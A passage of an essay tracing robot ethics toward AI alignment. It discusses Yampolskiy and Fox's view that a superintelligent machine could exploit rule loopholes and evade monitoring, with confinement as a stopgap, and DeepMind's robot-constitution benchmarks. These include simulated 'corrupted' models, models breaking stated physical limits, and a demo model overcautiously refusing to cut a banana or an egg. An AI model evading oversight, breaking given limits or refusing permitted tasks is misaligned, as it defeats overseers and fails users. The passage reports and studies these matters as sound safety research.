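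The trial was run by a European Union project called DustBot, not by the committee, but Paolo Dario, a founding co-chair of the committee, co-wrote the report. He later presented the case at a workshop at the German economics ministry, in a talk on how Europe might establish a legal framework for robots (Dario 2012, *Autonomous Systems and Robot Companions*). This put the evidence to practical use, but it was Dario's work rather than the committee's.

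Some speculation is unavoidable, because nobody has data on a robot that does not yet exist. Van Wynsberghe and Sharkey argue that robots are now entering homes and cities and that people can no longer wait for problems to occur before fixing them. Ljungblad, Nylander and Nørgaard would probably accept this, since they offered their approach as a complement to the philosophical one. How often ethicists get to work on actual machines matters more than whether they speculate. Twelve years after the DustCart report, de Pagter (2023) drew on observations from a collaborative robotics project and still saw a need for new ways to integrate ethics into robotics.

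### Was it too narrow?

Some parts of the charge of narrowness are fairer to the committee than others. Military robots came first in its statement of scope, and Ronald Arkin spoke on warfare at its Barcelona workshop in 2005. Veruggio and Operto thought the military use of robots was urgent enough to need its own investigation. But the special issue postponed the subject, so the committee emphasized war more in its aims than in its main publication.

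The complaint that the voices were mostly Western also needs qualifying, because the co-chairs listed in the committee's own description included two Japanese researchers, Kazuo Tanie and Atsuo Takanishi, alongside Dario and Veruggio, who worked in Italy, and Arkin, who worked in the United States. Takanishi spoke in Barcelona about how differently Japanese and Europeans perceive robots. Still, the discussion was among people from rich countries with large robotics industries.

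Capurro thought that the comparative ethics of robots across cultures was "still in its infancy". His main example was Japan, where a think tank had forecast that robots could fill the jobs of 3.5 million people by 2025. He thought this raised questions that depend on culture, such as how children and elderly people would react to being cared for by robots. The survey also describes Cosima Wagner's research on Japanese social robots and mentions that Japan rejected military uses of robot technology. Anyone who based robot ethics on the Japanese case would therefore have been unlikely to make warfare the top priority.

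Labour was on the committee's agenda, but its publications barely covered it. The organisers of the Kobe and Shanghai workshops asked for papers on jobs, and Veruggio and Operto's article lists the effects of technology on the global distribution of wealth and power. None of the seven articles in the special issue had labour as its main subject. Salvini and colleagues did remark that it would have been interesting to ask Peccioli's dustmen what they would think of a permanent robot. The dustmen had the most to lose, and the trial had not covered their views. Policing and bias received even less attention, as neither was among the topics listed for the Shanghai workshop.

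Scheutz, a former co-chair of the committee, made a related criticism with Arnold in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*. They pointed out that much of the research on ethics in human-robot interaction had looked at one person doing one task with one robot. Scheutz's own care robot of 2013, which was alone with a patient and had to follow a rule about medication, is an example. He and Arnold wanted researchers to study groups as well, and the less obvious effects of a robot's physical presence.

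van Wynsberghe and Sharkey go further towards social questions. Their list includes the loss and the quality of jobs, the effect of development practices on inequality, the disposal of old robots, and the choice to make a robot look male or female, black or white. They say that responsible robotics covers a wider area than robot ethics, mainly because it includes regulation and policy. They do not criticise the committee by name. They also agree with its 2011 editorial on the central point that responsibility must always fall on humans and never on the robot.

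The restarted committee has addressed some of these criticisms. One of its four chairs works in Brazil, so Latin America is now represented in the leadership. Its recent workshops have dropped military robots and cover subjects such as privacy, accessibility and job losses, though the calls for papers at Kobe and Shanghai had already included jobs.

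## Robot ethics, AI ethics and AI alignment

Roboethicists in 2011 knew about the more extreme fears about intelligent machines but mostly set them aside. The literature survey in that year's special issue covered service robots and armed robots. It deliberately left out whether robots might one day become sentient or claim rights, and whether people might create robots capable of annihilating mankind. It referred readers to other work on these questions, including a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on threats to human survival.

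The survey covered machine ethics but considered it too early to judge whether the methods would prove useful. It raised the concern that programmers would have to oversimplify moral life to fit it into a machine with limited understanding. It also suggested that a moral code for robot nannies or combat robots might do harm by encouraging people to use more of these robots.

The survey left out the possibility of catastrophe, which is a large part of why people work on AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, especially as the systems become more capable.

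### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

In October 2011, seven months after the special issue, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights are misguided. He wanted instead a science of safety engineering, whose challenge would be to build systems that can prove they are safe even if they repeatedly improve themselves.

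In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) complained that most writers on machine ethics merely argued about which existing school of ethics to program into a machine. These writers were also thinking of machines about as intelligent as humans or less so, whereas Yampolskiy and Fox were worried about machines far more intelligent than humans.

Their main argument is that no set of rules can cover every situation, and that rules may interact in ways nobody foresaw. A machine much more intelligent than its designers could find loopholes they had missed and get around any rule that blocked its goal. Punishment would not deter such a machine if it could evade monitoring, and people would have nothing to offer it in return for good behaviour. A good knowledge of morality would not be enough either, because a machine that correctly predicts how people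 answer moral questions may not be motivated to act on the answers.

Yampolskiy and Fox concluded that safety has to come from the machine's goals, which must be safe from the start and stay the same through thousands of redesigns, preferably with a mathematical proof each time. As a stopgap, they suggested confining a very intelligent machine and asking it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist who has devised two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of testing, could ask which to try first. A bad answer would delay the cure by three years, but it could not conceal a dangerous plan because a human devised both cures. They also wanted review boards that could restrict or ban research on general AI.

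The best reply to Yampolskiy and Fox's criticism is that safety engineering also needs ethics. A proof that a machine will keep its goal is only useful if the goal is a good one. They thought the goal had to take account of all human values together, which they described as complex, inconsistent and somewhat different from one society to another. Somebody therefore has to decide what the machine should do when values conflict, which is very close to the work they criticised. They also acknowledged that nobody could yet prove that a self-improving system would keep its goals. Their proposal was a research programme that a hospital buying a delivery robot could not have used.

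Others saw less of a conflict between the two approaches. According to *Towards Moral Machines*, a published discussion with them, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped found machine ethics, hold that ethics can be represented and computed. If they are right, ethical principles could be part of a machine's goals. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, shared the worry about self-improving AI but kept the older name, machine ethics, for the solution. They wanted it to work even for such an AI, and recommended basing it on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

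Yampolskiy and Fox had some knowledge of roboethics. They cite Veruggio's 2010 article, but only in a list of eleven terms for research on the ethics and safety of machines, and they do not discuss it. Their complaint about choosing between schools of ethics would not have applied to Veruggio, whose concern was the conduct of people who build robots. They also agreed with the committee's 2011 editorial that intelligent machines should be tools. However, one bibliography is weak evidence and cannot show whether other early writers on alignment had read the roboethicists.

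### The IEEE Global Initiative

AI ethics is the study of the moral and social effects of AI systems, such as bias, privacy and accountability. Within IEEE, the most important step from robots to AI in general was the Global Initiative of 2016, which dealt with autonomous and intelligent systems with or without bodies. Its report, *Ethically Aligned Design*, is a guideline that involved more than 250 experts, according to *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum et al., 2025).

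Some of the people in the initiative came from robotics. Its chair, Raja Chatila, had been president of RAS in 2014 and 2015. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, came to it from roboethics.

Raja Chatila, who chaired the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, had earlier been president of the committee's parent society, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society (RAS). This is evidence that the initiative and the society shared people, not that the committee influenced the initiative. The committee did very little in public during his presidency and had no known part in the initiative. The initiative's influence on RAS is better documented, and led to the ontology standard IEEE 7007.

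### Different questions about the same robot

Roboethics is the study of what people owe one another when they build and use robots. AI ethics covers much the same question for AI systems, most of which have no body. Machine ethics is about which rules a robot should follow, and alignment is the problem of making a trained system reliably pursue what its designers intended. Developers could answer the ethical questions in all three fields well and still fail to align a system.

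In Scheutz's care robot dilemma, the patient is in agony and the supervisor does not answer. If the designers decide that the robot may give medication only after the supervisor approves, a programmer can write this condition into a conventional robot's code, and the software checks it before the arm moves.

A robot that learns from examples may learn a different rule from the one its designers intended. Suppose a robot is meant to wait for a supervisor's approval before handing over a drug, and in every training example the supervisor agreed within a minute. A robot that had learned to wait for approval would then behave exactly like one that had learned to wait for a minute, and both would pass every test based on those examples. On the first night when nobody answered, the second robot would hand over the drug, although its designers had chosen the right rule and written it down.

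Engineers can reduce this risk by putting a conventional check around the learned system. But the check has to recognise what the robot is doing, for instance that it is holding medicine. If another learned system does the recognising, part of the original problem comes back.

### The 2025 road map

The road map by Araiza-Illan and colleagues began at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in September 2023, before the committee restarted. It appeared in December 2025, in the same issue of the society's magazine as the committee's special issue on robot ethics. Its 31 authors include Chatila, Pericle Salvini, who had reported on the DustCart trial, and Sara Ljungblad, who had criticised speculative robot ethics. Its short history of the subject credits the word "roboethics", the European roadmap of 2007 and discussions at ICRA, but does not name the committee.

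Araiza-Illan and colleagues object to treating robots as "merely physical embodiments of AI", because people might then assume that the debate on responsible AI already covers robots. Many robots, such as factory arms and devices that help disabled people to eat, may contain no AI. Conversely, a language model or a voice assistant is not a robot under the definition they adopt, which requires a physical mechanism that moves in its environment with some autonomy.

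A robot's physical presence adds several problems, most obviously the risk of injury. A pizza delivery robot shares the pavement with people who are not its customers, including people pushing prams, children on their own and people who have difficulty walking. People also tend to treat a machine that moves by itself as if it had intentions, especially if it looks human, which can lead to deception or one-sided attachment.

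A robot is also harder to get away from than an app. A user can uninstall an app, but a switched-off robot still stands in the room or blocks the pavement. Robots also have to act in real time, with limited power and computing hardware, in places that may differ from their training data.

These are good reasons for a separate discussion, although the values that Araiza-Illan and colleagues list, such as privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency, are mostly familiar from AI ethics. They reply that the same value can lead to different conclusions when applied to a robot. Privacy is a plausible example, since a camera that moves around a home can record much more than a user would type into a chatbot. Like the founders of roboethics, they place responsibility with humans, not machines.

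They admit that they mostly represent the Global North and Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that their interests may have skewed the result. They also say they did not cover the legal aspect, which is a serious gap in a guide for policy makers, as Salvini's experience with DustCart suggests.

### Written constitutions for robots

These fields now overlap most directly in robots controlled by large AI models. Many of these robots use vision-language models, which process images and text together. The 2011 survey reported a common view that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics had no practical use because robots lacked the understanding to apply them. A vision-language model can at least read such laws and try to apply them to a scene.

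In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tested how well robot "constitutions" work. These are rules of safe behaviour in ordinary language, which engineers place in front of every request to the model. The researchers also published a set of safety questions called the ASIMOV Benchmark.

The researchers produced many of the questions and rules through the same process. They took a harmless picture from a robot's camera and had a model suggest an addition that would make the scene dangerous, such as a small child or a chainsaw, which an image generator then added. The model then generated situations for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and rules to stop the robot from following the bad ones. One rule forbids the robot to point a running chainsaw at any living being.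 Other questions came from American hospital reports of injuries, from science fiction and from ethical dilemmas.

To improve a rule, Sermanet and colleagues had a model generate a case in which the rule would fail and then amend the rule to cover it. Asimov's First Law, for example, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. An amendment requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

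The main test was whether the model agreed with human judges about which instructions were undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues ran it twice for each constitution. In the second run they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still to obey the constitution, in order to imitate a model that somebody had corrupted. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Corrupted | Average |
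|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from robot images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is much higher than the result without a constitution, but most of the gain comes from the corrupted runs. In normal use, the longest constitution in the table was only about four percentage points better than none, and slightly worse than two lines about a good person. Even the four-point gain is uncertain, because the model without a constitution had to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction was desirable. Long, specific rules seem to help mainly when the model's own judgment is bad. Amendments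 raised one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but every amended version of Asimov's laws in the published comparison had a lower average than the original.

Some failures in a live demonstration involved common sense. The model refused to let a user cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regarded that classification as a moral judgment on which people disagree. They concluded that no constitution is perfect and that a model needs common sense to interpret one. They did not intend their own constitution for uses that require safety guarantees.

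### Tests of whether robots follow the rules

Agreement with human judges is an incomplete test, because a model that correctly labels an instruction as dangerous may still carry it out. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the benchmark that comes a little closer to testing action. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 pictures, each paired with a physical limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg".

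The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did much worse when they had to apply a limit to a picture, for instance by pointing to the objects the robot could safely lift. Models from the three families tested broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Each prompt included the limit, so the results are fairly direct evidence that a model may fail to follow a rule it has been given. The errors were probably often due to poor perception or limited knowledge of hardware, since they were most common for the shape and type of the robot's gripper. After further training on only 200 examples, one DeepMind model had a lower error rate than all the major models. No robot moved in these tests, and the companies have since replaced the models.

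DeepMind also used the first benchmark to test its own Gemini Robotics-ER models after training them on similar questions, according to its technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025). Sermanet and colleagues kept the training and test questions separate, but a good score could still partly reflect familiarity with the style of question.

Many new robots use vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. *HazardArena* (2026) compares pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that need the same movements in the same layout, so a robot that can do the safe task cannot fail the unsafe one simply for lack of skill. Training on safe examples alone could make the models more skilful without teaching them to avoid the unsafe version, which would make them more dangerous. The researchers also tried using a separate model to check for hazards during operation, and training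 on examples of refusal.

*STAGE* (2026) deals with robots whose actions do not reflect the meaning of an instruction even though that meaning can be recovered from the model. It presents a tool that can flag an action aimed at the wrong target before the robot carries it out. According to the paper, the tool does not check for collisions or a secure grip and is not a sufficient safeguard for real robots.

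Formal rules are also in use again, now to check behaviour. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark for driving and navigation that translates written safety requirements into formal logic and checks the machine's actual path against them. These requirements resemble the formal norms of IEEE 7007, but the benchmark tests a learned system's behaviour after the event and does not need the system to reason with the norms. Another survey, *From bits to atoms* (2026), argues that safety tests in general must move from text to physical action.

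According to IT Brief UK, DeepMind announced that its later model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is its safest robotics model so far on the second ASIMOV benchmark. The company also released ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, reports that a task is impossible or asks a human for help, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

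The two DeepMind papers of 2025 do not draw on the roboethics literature. Sermanet and colleagues cite Asimov, Bostrom and many papers on alignment, but neither Veruggio nor the Andersons. The closest work that Jindal and colleagues cite is an overview of the ethics of self-driving vehicles. They took the physical limits they use partly from industrial safety standards.

Sermanet and colleagues nevertheless faced some of the roboethicists' questions. One generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision. They thought this would be absurd in many places but might suit a health-care establishment, so they wanted people to review and edit the rules for each setting. They also suggested that the people affected could vote on what a robot should do, but left it to others to collect views from different cultures and workplaces. The committee's 2011 editorial had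 given roboethics the same task of deciding what counts as acceptable behaviour.
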